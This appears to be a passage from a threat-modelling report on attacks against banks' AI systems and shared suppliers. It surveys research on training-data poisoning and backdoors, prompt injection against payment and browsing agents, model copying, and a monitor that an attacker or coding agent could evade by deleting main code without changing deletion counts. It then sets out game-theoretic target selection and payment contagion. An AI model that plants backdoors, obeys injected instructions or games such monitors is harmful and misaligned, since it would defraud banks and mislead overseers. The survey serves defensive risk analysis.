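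The fixed-step agent did much worse, losing 61% of its money, when Yan and colleagues falsified its record of what it owned. The record always showed that it held a certain share, so it kept selling that share and built up a huge bet against a rising price. The other agent's record always showed no holdings, so it kept buying and earned slightly more than usual by taking larger risks. The test covered only one month and left out trading fees, so it can't be used to estimate typical losses, but the second agent's gain shows that good results do not prove that an agent's data is sound. An attacker needs access inside the firm to falsify such records. The attack suits a state that wants a bank to lose track of its positions better than it suits a thief, who gets none of the money the agent loses.

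### Backdoors in models and suppliers

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a chosen signal appears. If T(x) is an input x with the signal added, the attacker wants the model F to satisfy

F(T(x)) = y for every x,

where y is the answer he has chosen, while F(x) stays almost unchanged for inputs without the signal. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models that read tables, lists three ways to plant one: through the training data, through the software that trains the model, or by editing the finished model. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives a financial illustration, in which a supplier releases a fraud-review model that normally sends suspicious payments for review but lets them through when the signal is present. That paper's experiments covered other tasks, such as routing customer support requests.

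A bank's usual accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary inputs give ordinary results. Nassiri and colleagues needed to alter only 10 of 2,000 examples. One model then classified 96% of malicious records carrying the signal as harmless, and the other 99.7%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. The data was network traffic, and the signal was a set of implausibly extreme values that a simple range check at a bank might catch. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records the models read had no consistent effect, even when choosing a fifth of them, so the ability to write false records mattered much more than the share of data influenced.

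An attacker may not need access to the company that trains a language model, because much of the training text comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

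Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in this experiment, whereas an individual could write 250.

The poisoned models produced gibberish when they met a certain phrase. A saboteur could use that to stop a bank's agents from working on a chosen day, but a thief would need something more useful, such as redirected payments. Redirecting payments is a much more precise behaviour, and this experiment does not show that 250 documents could produce it. In smaller tests, Souly and colleagues made models switch from English to German, or obey harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean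 text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Even the largest model tested is far smaller than those that banks rent from the leading companies.

Attackers can also target fraud models that several banks train together. In federated learning, each bank trains the model on its own customers' data and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server. This protects privacy but prevents the server from checking the data. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on lending data in which one participant planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A state that controls a participating bank could do this without breaking into any system.

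*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses a hypothetical scenario, set in 2028, to explain why a state might poison an AI system's training data. Chinese intelligence officers poison public code that an American company uses to train its coding agent. The agent then adds subtle flaws to software when it detects an American customer. Major banks are among those that install the software, and the officers use the flaws to get into financial transaction systems. Poisoning one supplier gives them access to many banks, and no bank's own security staff would have seen an intruder.

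In 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, which allowed users to get past the model's safety limits. The case rests on an account he co-wrote, and no bank was involved, but it suggests that a private individual can influence a widely used model.

Backdoors suit attackers who can wait. The attacker has to plant the poisoned data before training starts, cannot be sure which banks will use the model, and may lose the backdoor in the next version. A state preparing for a possible crisis might readily accept this delay and uncertainty, but a thief rarely would unless he had an accomplice at the bank or its supplier who could edit a finished model.

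### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish them. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document that an agent will read. The hypothetical payment agent from the inventory reads invoices from outsiders, so any supplier, real or fake, can send it text.

In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a customer asks a banking agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send the money to the attacker. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences stopped every attack that used fixed wording. But real attackers can change their wording when it fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents that use websites on 1,024 tasks. Attacks with fixed wording succeeded in at most 4% of them. With up to 64 attempts to revise the wording, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in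 31% of tasks, against GPT-5.5 in 65%, and against the other five agents in 79% to 95%.

Those results also qualify Wang and Saxena's comparison of false news with injected instructions. Their injected instructions had fixed wording, so a persistent attacker may be able to achieve far more than 14%.

Attacks also succeeded more often when they tried only to change the agent's answer than when they tried to make it change something on the website. The success rates were 41% and 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5. Paying a bill resembles the second goal, so it may be easier to corrupt the reason the agent gives a clerk for approving a payment than to make the agent send the payment itself. The tests did not involve banks, and an attacker who sent a bank 64 invoices would leave evidence each time. He could avoid that by practising on his own copy of the agent, since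 many firms rent the same few models, but he would have to guess the bank's instructions to it.

Attackers can also deceive a bank whose payment system works exactly as designed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system in which digital signatures prove that a customer authorised a purchase. In ten normal trials, nothing went wrong. In ten trials with hidden text in a product listing, the agent ranked the attacker's product first every time. In ten more that tried to extract other customers' data, it exposed some twice. Every transaction had valid signatures, but they could not show that someone had manipulated the agent's choice. With only ten trials, the true rate of data exposure could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

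Security staff should also look beyond the average success rate of attacks. *FinVault* (2026) tests ten models as agents in six areas, including lending, insurance and payments. In addition to the average, it counts a weakness as exploitable if any one of eight techniques works, which is closer to what a patient attacker would experience.

Prompt injection is useful to both criminals and states. A thief can use it to redirect a payment, and needs only an address to send a document containing the injected prompt. A spy can use it to get information from the agent. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) examined this kind of attack using a simulated banking agent. A saboteur could send many firms a document that makes their agents hold every payment, although such a crude attack would probably be quick to trace.

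### Stealing or copying a model

An attacker can copy a model by stealing its files or by collecting its answers and training an imitation on them. Stealing the files requires a break-in or an insider. The more each answer reveals, the fewer answers an imitation needs. If the bank in the earlier example returned the exact score, an attacker who knew the form of the model could work out its four weights from four well-chosen payments. If the bank only allowed or blocked each payment, the attacker would learn much less from each one, and would need about seven payments to find the cut-off for the amount alone to within 1% of the possible range.

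A thief would use a copied fraud model mainly for practice. He can test thousands of payments on it without losing a card, then use the ones that work on the real model. Nassiri and colleagues did something similar with their network data. They trained an imitation on the probabilities that each model gave, then altered records to fool the imitation. These records usually fooled the real model more often than records with random changes of the same size. A bank's customers do not normally see probabilities, and Lunghi and colleagues consider this approach extremely hard for card thieves, who would also need a large set of labelled payments. It would be much easier for an insider, or for an intruder who can read the model's scores.

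A state could use a copied model in the same way to test payments that break sanctions. It might also want to copy a clearing house's margin model to estimate in advance which members a price shock would leave short of cash. Many clearing houses publish much about their methods, so the copy might add little. A trading firm's model has a resale value that a fraud model lacks, because a competitor could trade with it. None of the experiments described here copied a working bank's model, so the claims about who would want one are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

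### Rare, unprofitable or unseen?

Nearly all this evidence comes from laboratories. Confirmed attacks on banks' models are few compared with ordinary intrusions. The South Korean break-ins relied on ordinary security failures. The false business records in the Indian cases resemble poisoning of the data an AI system consults, but CERT-In did not say that the attackers deceived any such system.

Sophisticated attacks on models may be rare because criminals do well without them. Card fraud cost $33.4 billion worldwide in 2024, according to figures that Zeng, Bi and colleagues cite. Lunghi and colleagues refer to earlier evidence that most fraudsters do not seem to adapt to a cardholder's habits before first using a stolen card. A thief can also trick the customer into making the payment, which gives the model less to detect because the device and password are genuine. But the boundary between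 fraud and evasion is blurred. A thief who keeps his payments small because large ones get blocked is evading a model, even if he doesn't know it exists. Crude evasion is therefore probably common, unlike the methods in the research papers.

Whether those methods would pay depends on the kind of model the bank uses. Suppose each successful fraud on a stolen card brings in £400. Against the random forest in the simulated data, the program raises the success rate from about 18% to 28%, which is worth £40 a card. Against the neural network, the rise from 19% to 97% is worth £312. The thief does not know in advance which kind of model he faces, and may need to try hundreds of cards to find out.

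Some attacks could be going unnoticed. When a fraud gets past a model, the bank refunds the customer and records a loss, but it may never investigate whether the thief was lucky or had learned the model's threshold for flagging transactions. An unused backdoor has no victims, and banks have little reason to publicise the attacks they do discover. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that there are no backdoors, particularly none planted by states.

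Few prompt injection cases have been recorded, most likely because attackers lack targets while few firms use AI agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments. As more firms do so, attackers will have more reason to try, and the small number of past cases will be a poor guide to future risk.

A bank can learn more about attacks on its AI systems from its own records. If thieves are learning how its fraud model works, the frauds the model missed should often follow several blocked attempts that differ only slightly, and many should score just below the threshold. The bank also has to keep a copy of everything its AI agents read, because otherwise it cannot tell whether an agent followed a hidden instruction or made an ordinary mistake.

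## Predicting which target each attacker will choose

Many of the attacks described so far would work against either a single bank or a company that supplies a hundred banks. Threat modellers have to predict which one each attacker will choose, because a bank can strengthen its own defences but has little say over its supplier's. Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors derive a formula for this choice in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They wrote in a personal capacity and call the paper preliminary. Its numbers are illustrative, so it can help to explain how an attacker's aim affects the choice of target, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

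### Accidents and attacks

Nagaraj and Lee describe a harmful event by its channel (how the problem gets in), its payload (what it does) and its trigger (what decides when and where it happens). The event is an accident if the trigger is unrelated to how the system is built or defended, and an attack if someone studies the system and picks the time and place that suit them best.

Suppose a software update makes the payment agents at 100 banks hold every payment. A programmer's mistake would have been just as likely if the software served only ten banks, but an intruder who planted the fault may have chosen the supplier because it served 100, and waited for the day when most people get their wages.

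The number of customers therefore affects the two risks differently. One common measure of extreme risk is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst given share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose an accident has a probability p, costs every firm an amount M, and is rarer than the share s of worst cases examined. In a large group of firms, the expected shortfall per firm is about

M × p ÷ s + m,

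where m is a firm's average loss from ordinary causes. With M = 1, p = 3%, s = 5% and m = 0.15, this comes to 0.75. The number of firms does not appear in the formula, so the risk to each one is the same whether the supplier has 50 customers or 5,000.

In an attack, the attacker influences p. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the attacker tries harder as the prize grows, so with K firms using the supplier, the chance of an attack is K ÷ 2,000. The expected shortfall per firm is 0.16 with one firm, 0.75 with 60, and 1.15 with 100 or more. Each new customer makes the supplier a better target, which increases the risk for its existing customers.

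An attacker can also choose where to start. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a network in which each affected firm passes the problem to an average of two others. A fault that started at a random firm reached about 64% of the network on average, while an attack that started at a well-connected firm reached about 80%.

Other models leave out the attacker's choice. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulated how a compromise would spread from AI vendors to banks, using artificial data on 60 vendors and 220 banks. The simulation starts with a vendor already compromised and treats an outage, a corrupted model and a data theft as the same kind of damage, so it can estimate the harm from an attack but cannot predict whom a thief or a state would attack. The average simulated loss from compromising a top vendor was 8.3 times the loss from a mid-sized one, although the top vendors scored only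 3.1 times as high for importance. If real losses also grow this fast, an attacker who wants to do harm has even more reason to target the largest vendors. Leytes, who works for the financial crime software company NICE Actimize, warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast.

Harm that AI agents cause without anyone directing them would usually count as an accident. But if an agent looks for ways around a bank's controls to finish its task, those controls influence what it does, just as they would influence an attacker.

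### When the shared provider is the better target

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker's payoff is

λ × H − c − Π.

H is the harm the attacker expects to cause, and λ (lambda) is how much he values each unit of it. The cost of the attack is c, and Π is the penalty he expects, such as arrest or retaliation, allowing for the chance that nobody catches him. λ is high for a state that wants disruption, because harm is its aim, and low for a thief, because most of the harm he does brings him no money.

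The attacker chooses between a shared provider and a single firm. The comparison uses six more symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Number of firms that depend on the provider |
| M | Expected harm to each of those firms if he attacks the provider |
| v | Expected harm if he attacks a single firm directly |
| c_c | Cost of attacking the provider |
| c_i | Cost of attacking the single firm |
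| Π_c | Expected penalty for attacking the provider |

The model treats the penalty for attacking a single firm as negligible. The provider is therefore the better target if

λMK − c_c − Π_c > λv − c_i.

Solving for K gives the threshold

K* = (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) ÷ (λM).

Above K* firms, the attacker prefers the provider. Below it, he prefers the single firm.

Let M be 1 and v be 5, so that a direct attack does five times as much harm to a bank as an attack through its provider. Let the provider cost 10 to attack and the single bank 1. A thief with a λ of 0.1 who expects a penalty of 40 has a threshold of

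(10 + 40 − 1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = 495 firms.

A state with a λ of 5 that expects no penalty has a threshold of

(10 + 0 − 1 + 25) ÷ 5 = 6.8 firms.

If 100 firms use the same model, the state attacks the company that supplies it and the thief does not.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of attacking the provider from 10 to 2. The thief's threshold falls to 415 and the state's to 5.2, so with 100 firms neither changes target. The original cost mattered little to the state, which spent 10 to cause harm it valued at 500. The thief's main concern is the penalty, which is four times the original cost and stays the same when hacking gets cheaper.

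Changing the penalty makes much more difference:

| Attacker | λ | Π_c | K* when c_c is 10 | K* when c_c is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who fears arrest | 0.1 | 40 | 495 | 415 |
| Thief beyond the reach of the police | 0.1 | 0 | 95 | 15 |
| State that expects no retaliation | 5 | 0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| State that expects heavy retaliation | 5 | 500 | 106.8 | 105.2 |

With 100 firms, the thief whom the police can't reach would choose the provider, but at the original cost he would only break even. The lower cost gives him a profit of 8, so cheap AI matters most for criminals whom a government protects. The state that expects heavy retaliation makes the same choice as the thief who fears arrest. Such a state could be a country whose own trade depends on the payment system it might attack.

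The formula also leaves out the option of attacking neither target. In this example the thief would lose 0.5 even on the single bank, because the attack costs 1 and the harm is worth only 0.5 to him, so he would do better not to attack. AI should make attacks on single banks cheaper too. If c_i falls from 1 to 0.2, the thief gains 0.3 per attack and starts robbing single banks. For an ordinary thief, this is probably the main effect of cheaper attacks, and it agrees with the earlier calculation that small lenders become worth robbing.

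AI could change the state's choice by making attacks on providers more likely to succeed. M is the expected harm, so it includes the chance of success. If one in 20 attacks on the provider works, M falls to 0.05 and the threshold for the state that expects no retaliation rises to 136 firms. With 100 firms, that state would attack a single bank. If AI then doubles its chance against the provider, the threshold drops to 68 and the state switches to the provider, unless its chance against the single bank has also improved. A team should therefore watch tests of AI against well-defended networks more closely than the price of an attempt.

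In the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to make shared technology more dangerous, but for a different reason. They expect AI to find weaknesses faster and in more places, so flaws in widely used software and cloud services could threaten the whole financial system. Their argument applies even if no attacker sets out to hit a shared provider.

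The single target is sometimes a cryptocurrency exchange rather than an ordinary bank. An exchange holds so much money in one place that v may be far higher than 5. For the thief beyond the reach of the police, raising v to 50 increases the threshold from 95 to 140, so with 100 firms he would choose the exchange. North Korea's state-directed thieves are in roughly this position, and their largest known thefts have been from exchanges.

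### Why past incidents mislead

Banks usually estimate rare losses from past losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this fails for attacks because the attackers behind most recorded incidents are not the ones who would cause the worst loss.

Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that a state successfully attacks a shared provider and costs the banking system £10 billion. In all other years, criminals cause losses of up to £1.5 billion. The worst 1% of years will then all be years with a state attack, because these attacks happen in 4% of years and cause larger losses than criminals do. A supervisor who calculates the expected shortfall for those years will therefore get £10 billion, even if losses from crime double.

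If the supervisor looks at the worst 5% of years instead, a fifth of them are merely bad years for crime, and the average is at most

(4 × £10 billion + 1 × £1.5 billion) ÷ 5 = £8.3 billion.

In general, if the chance of the state's attack exceeds the share of cases examined, the expected shortfall depends on that attack alone.

If the supervisor has ten years of records, there is a 66% chance that they contain no state attack. In that case, the supervisor would estimate an expected shortfall of £1.5 billion at most, less than a sixth of the true figure. Collecting more reports of ordinary crime makes the estimate of ordinary crime more precise but does not correct this error. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, the attacker who matters most may cause no incidents before the major one. State operations can also be reported late. Pape's report on the robbery of more than 300 US organisations appeared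 in August 2026, about two years after the campaign.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 4% annual chance of a state attack, which nobody has measured. If the chance is 0.2%, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is at most £3.2 billion, and criminals can account for more than a third of that. Ten years without a state attack would be unsurprising at either rate, so the supervisor cannot use the record to decide whether to plan for £3.2 billion or £10 billion. The model also assumes that criminals never cause a loss as large as the state's, which may be wrong, since malware can spread much further than its makers intended.

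A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that a bank is safe from a state, and it doesn't show that an attack is likely either. A team arguing for the higher figure needs other evidence for its probability estimate.

### Does detection push attackers elsewhere?

Nagaraj and Lee find that better detection can increase the harm from attacks that a bank cannot detect. In this part of their model, the attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the bank monitors and one that it cannot see. As the bank spends more on monitoring, the monitored route becomes less rewarding, so the attacker moves effort to the hidden one.

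Let S be the bank's spending on detection. A full unit of effort brings the attacker h_D × e^(−S) on the monitored route and h_U on the hidden one. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra effort on either route stops paying. The share of effort he puts into the hidden route is

1 ÷ (1 + (h_D × e^(−S) ÷ h_U)^(1/(1−α))).

Nagaraj and Lee set h_D to 1, h_U to 0.4 and α to 0.5, which gives these results:

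| Detection spending | Effort on the hidden route | Harm by the monitored route | Harm by the hidden route | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 99.8% | less than 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The hidden route may be something the bank's monitors don't measure. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a monitor counts how often a coding agent deletes things but does not record what it deletes. An attacker could delete main code instead of scratch files without changing the number of deletions, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not help. Similarly, a bank that checks payments for unusual amounts might miss a thief who changes the approval records first.

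Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection "feeds the tail", meaning that it makes the worst cases worse. In their example, however, total harm falls by more than 60%. The bank is better off without the extra monitoring only if harm by the hidden route is at least 3.7 times as bad, per unit, as harm by the monitored one. That is possible, because they associate the hidden route with irreversible harm, and they argue elsewhere that no amount of monitoring can prevent such harm. A bank would need to compare the two kinds of harm before drawing their conclusion.

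The result also depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort and always using all of it. If he can instead buy as much effort as he likes at a constant price, he puts effort into each route until a little more would cost more than it brings in. Monitoring one route then makes him attack less overall, without changing what he does with the other.

The assumption of fixed effort roughly fits a state agency with 100 trained officers and orders to get into a particular bank, but not a gang that rents AI agents by the hour. If AI relieves the shortage of skilled staff, the assumption will fit fewer attackers. A team should therefore expect detection to discourage many thieves, but to divert a state that is determined to reach one bank.

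Nagaraj and Lee also calculate an attacker capability above which a bank should spend its whole budget on prevention and nothing on detection. In their example the threshold is about 2.5, on a scale with no real-world unit, so no bank could tell whether an attacker is above it. A bank that followed the advice would also stop catching the noisy, AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC was seeing in November.

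Spending on security can also lead an attacker to choose a different target. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models how AI affects attackers and defenders. In the model, the attacker picks the organisation with the highest B × q, where B is the prize and q is the chance of success. For example, an attempt on a large bank with a £1 million prize and a 10% chance of success is worth £100,000 on average, while an attempt on a small lender with a £50,000 prize and a 50% chance is worth £25,000. The attacker therefore chooses the large bank, although it is better protected. If the bank reduces his chance of success to 2%, an attempt on it is worth only £20,000, and he switches to the small lender.

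*The Adversarial Discount* infers that organisations spend too much on their own defence, because it assumes that part of the benefit comes from diverting the attacker to someone else. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that banks spend too little on prevention, because they assume that a compromise spreads from bank to bank, so one bank's prevention also protects its neighbours. The first assumption better fits a thief who empties accounts, and Nagaraj and Lee's better fits a state that wants to disrupt the whole system.

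### Criminals who attack shared suppliers

Thieves belong in a bank's threat model for a shared supplier, as several cases show, although the worked example might suggest leaving them out. In August 2026, a group called ShinyHunters broke into Jack Henry, which supplies core systems to many small US banks and credit unions. According to Banking Exchange's *Jack Henry Cyberattack Compromises Client Data*, the group got in through voice phishing, phone calls that trick employees into giving access. It then tried to extort the company, which refused to pay, as Retail Banker International reported.

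In the same month, the ransomware gang LockBit threatened to publish data belonging to U.S. Bancorp. *U.S. Bank says breach claims related to fourth-party incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the bank traced the claim to a contractor for one of its suppliers and found no evidence of a break-in to its own systems. LockBit published no samples of the data, so its claim remains unproven. A breach at another supplier, Marquis, affected 80 banks and 824,000 consumers, according to American Banker's *Marquis breach toll rises to 80 banks, 824,000 consumers*.

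These cases are consistent with the formula. Jack Henry has more than 7,200 clients, far above even the cautious thief's threshold of 495. Extortion also makes shared suppliers more attractive to thieves, because a criminal can demand money from the supplier, its customers or both without learning how to send a payment from any bank. He can therefore turn a larger share of the harm into money, which raises his λ.

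The formula could have explained the opposite behaviour just as easily. If ShinyHunters had left Jack Henry alone, a higher penalty or a lower λ would have accounted for it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has measured these numbers. They suggest using tests of AI models' hacking abilities to gauge what attackers can do, but such tests mainly help estimate the costs and the chance of success. To estimate λ and Π_c, researchers would need to know which targets attackers considered and rejected, which rarely becomes public.

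The model is also inconsistent about thieves. Nagaraj and Lee say that the value a thief can extract has a limit, but in their formula it grows with every extra firm. If the cautious thief can make money from the harm to at most 200 firms, he gains at most 20, while his cost and expected penalty total 50. He would therefore never attack the provider, however many customers it had. A limit is the more realistic assumption for thieves who have to launder what they steal.

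The model leaves out a third option for attackers, which is to attack many users of the same product one by one. ShinyHunters claimed to have done this in June with servers running Oracle's PeopleSoft software at more than 100 organisations, according to UT Austin's *ShinyHunters targets Oracle PeopleSoft at 100-plus universities and colleges* (2026). The attackers develop the method once, and each victim then takes only a little more work. They do not need to break into the software company, so a bank that only checks whether its supplier is secure would overlook this route.

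### Counting the firms at risk

A supplier's client list is a poor estimate of K, because K should count only the firms a particular attack can harm. Jack Henry told all of its clients about the August breach, but the stolen information related to fewer than ten of them. Jack Henry (2026) said the intruders had reached a limited part of its internal corporate network and none of the systems that process clients' daily business. K was below ten for this attack, but it could be in the thousands for an attack that stopped those processing systems.

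The client list can also omit institutions that depend on the model through a supplier. Pape (2026) reports in *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* that Jack Henry chose Google's AI to help defend its clients, while its competitors Fiserv and FIS chose OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively. A credit union that has never signed a contract with Google may now depend on Google's model through Jack Henry. It would appear in K for an attack on that model but not on Google's customer list. The bank's inventory can help if it records the suppliers' suppliers.

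### Blame and hired help

Nagaraj and Lee model attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, as a single penalty that the attacker knows in advance. In practice, attribution takes time and may fail. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft in less than a week, but early reports on the June attack on four Iranian banks did not name an attacker. An attacker can also reduce the expected penalty by making the evidence harder to interpret, which may take less effort than finding a less defended target.

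The model also has only one attacker, although states and criminals sometimes work together. Consider again the state that expects heavy retaliation, with 100 firms using the provider. If it attacks the provider itself, its payoff is

500 − 10 − 500 = −10,

so it prefers the single bank, which is worth 25 − 1 = 24. But suppose it can hire the thief who fears arrest, and nobody can trace the link. The state then avoids the penalty and would pay him up to 476. He needs no more than 50 to cover his costs and the risk of arrest. Neither of them would have attacked this provider alone, yet both gain from a deal. Nagaraj and Lee note that attackers who shared the cost of an attack would have a lower threshold. Hiring can matter even more, because it separates the attacker who wants the harm from the one who risks the punishment.

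For each shared provider, a team can estimate what access would be worth to the attacker who values it most. If that is far more than it would cost a criminal group to break in, the team should assume that somebody may do so to sell the access.

### Predictions that do not need the numbers

Some of the model's conclusions hold whatever values a team enters. If attacking the provider takes more resources or brings a heavier penalty than attacking one bank, and the harm grows with the number of firms using the provider, an attacker who values harm more will switch to the provider when fewer firms use it. A state that wants disruption and has little fear of punishment should therefore be near the top of the list of threats to any widely used provider, even if no state has ever attacked it.

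For spies, H needs to stand for the value of what they can read, because they want information and may do no visible harm. The same reasoning then applies, since a spy who gets into a provider that handles data for 100 banks can read about the customers of all 100.

Thieves and states may therefore choose the same supplier, so it is more useful to predict which part of the supplier each will attack. Thieves will look for data they can hold for ransom or a way to redirect payments, while a state that wants disruption will look for systems whose failure would stop many banks at once. For a bank that relies on Jack Henry, the August breach is evidence of how well the company protects its office network from thieves, but hardly any evidence of how well its processing systems would withstand an attack by a state.

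## Payment, clearing and messaging systems as strategic targets

Banks rely on shared systems to pay one another, clear trades and exchange instructions, and the failure of these systems would stop the most banks at once. Governments may want to attack, protect or control them for reasons unrelated to theft. The harm from an attack depends largely on how a cash shortage spreads between banks and how quickly staff find a workaround.

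### What makes a system strategic

A payment system is hard to replace if its users don't have enough money on hand to make the same payments through another system. American banks settle many large payments through CHIPS, a private network, and many currency trades through CLS. Both offset what each bank owes against what others owe it, so little money has to move. If they failed, banks could turn to Fedwire, but it settles every payment in full. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimates that banks would then have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves, the money they hold at the central bank.

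A system's importance also depends on how many institutions rely on it, which makes some ordinary banks strategic targets. The five most active banks send close to half of all Fedwire payments by value, so an attacker could disrupt payments across the country by targeting those banks, without breaching Fedwire.

Governments also value these systems as sources of leverage and intelligence. The European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. Both had legal authority over SWIFT, and a government without that authority could get similar power only by breaking into the system.

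### How a shortage spreads

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) gives an example with four banks. Bank 4 has $50 in reserves, expects $100 each from Banks 2 and 3, and has to pay Bank 1 $200.

1. An attack on Bank 3's technology supplier stops Bank 3 from sending its $100.
2. Other banks can still pay Bank 3, so money builds up in its account and goes no further.
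3. Bank 4 now has $150 and needs $200.
4. Bank 4 can borrow the missing $50 or delay its payment. If it delays the whole payment, Bank 1 receives $200 less than it expected, and a $50 gap at one bank has become a $200 gap at the next.

None of these banks has lost money. Each is solvent but short of cash when it needs it, so its capital, which absorbs losses, does little to help.

Fear can make a payment disruption worse. A bank that is unsure whether others will pay it may hold back its own payments, which gives other banks a reason to do the same. Economists found signs that banks did this after the September 2001 attacks, when damage in lower Manhattan cut some banks' communications.

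### A simulated attack on the largest banks

Eisenbach and colleagues used records of Fedwire payments from 2018 to measure how far a shortage could spread. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day that year. For each day, they deleted every payment one large bank had sent, left all other payments unchanged, and recalculated each bank's end-of-day reserves. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below its own past average.

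In a simulation where one of the five most active banks sent no payments for a day, about 6% of the other institutions became impaired. These were mostly large and held 38% of the network's assets. The published version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowers that share to 31%. If the outage continued, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

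An attack at the worst time of year would do about 11% more damage than one on a typical day. Choosing the worst date for a particular bank would add another 38%. To find that date, an attacker would need to know the bank's payment patterns in detail. A spy could learn them by reading the bank's records for a year, so intelligence gathering can make later sabotage more harmful.

Attacks on small banks could also impair the largest ones. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 9% of days, there was a group of domestic banks, each with assets under $10 billion, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions. With a limit of $50 billion, such a group existed on 40% of days. Until recently, an attacker would have needed a lot of skilled labour to stop a dozen banks from making payments on the same morning. AI agents reduce that labour, although the attacker would still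 have to work out which banks to target.

Hoarding hardly changed the number of impaired banks, but the payments that banks withheld could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP.

The simulation makes the harsh assumptions that the attacked bank sends no payments all day, nobody finds another way to pay, and the Federal Reserve does not step in. The threshold for impairment is a judgement, because outsiders do not know how little cash a bank can tolerate. On the other hand, the main results could understate the harm, because they cover a single day and count only institutions whose size is known, about half of Fedwire's participants. The figures are best read as the size of the problem that emergency measures would have to solve.

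### A real attack on a service provider

Kotidis and Schreft used confidential records of an attack to study what happens when people do respond. The attack lasted several days and hit a company through which more than 50 banks and other institutions sent their Fedwire payments. The paper does not identify the company, the date or the type of attack.

The company discovered the intrusion and took its own systems offline to limit the damage, so the outage was partly a defensive decision. An intruder who wants to cause an outage may only need the supplier to detect the intrusion and be unsure how far it has spread.

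To isolate the effect, Kotidis and Schreft compared the company's customers with other banks, before and during the attack. On the first day, the customers sent 33% fewer payments than they otherwise would have, and 46% less by value. The shortfall in value shrank to about 20% over the middle days and 18% on the last.

The customers switched to slower ways of sending payments. Fedwire has a website where staff can enter payments, and a telephone service that usually takes three payments per call. Staff need authorisation and must know the identity checks in advance, and many were slow to start. Only 74% of the customers sent any payment on the first day, compared with 93% normally. Later that day they prioritised larger payments, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening.

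Their shortage still reached banks that had never used the company. Banks that normally got a larger share of their incoming payments from the affected customers received less during the attack. Small banks with thin reserves became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Some larger ones borrowed from other institutions, and the largest ran down their reserves. These banks also sent payments in the evening, and together these steps mostly kept them from passing the shortage on.

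Kotidis and Schreft calculate that the attack disrupted 0.32% of the value of Fedwire payments on its first day. They conclude that emergency measures cut the damage by more than half, since the company's customers normally sent 0.7% of the total. This may overstate the effect of those measures, because the 46% estimate behind it averages over pairs of banks, while the total value the customers sent fell by 72% from the same day a week earlier. Using the 72% figure, the attack disrupted about 0.5% of payments by value, and the emergency measures prevented less than a third of the potential disruption.

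Even 0.5% is far below the result of the simulation, in which the failure of a major provider impaired banks holding 60% of assets. The gap is mainly because the simulated provider served several large banks, while none of the American banks that regulators class as globally important used the company hit in the real attack. Ten banks send about 60% of Fedwire payments. The real attack is good evidence that mid-sized banks can improvise for a few days, but it does not show that one of those ten could enter its payments by hand.

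The 2023 version of the study found that a customer's size made almost no difference to how well it kept sending payments, but the published version, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025), reports that large banks performed better.

### Cyber runs

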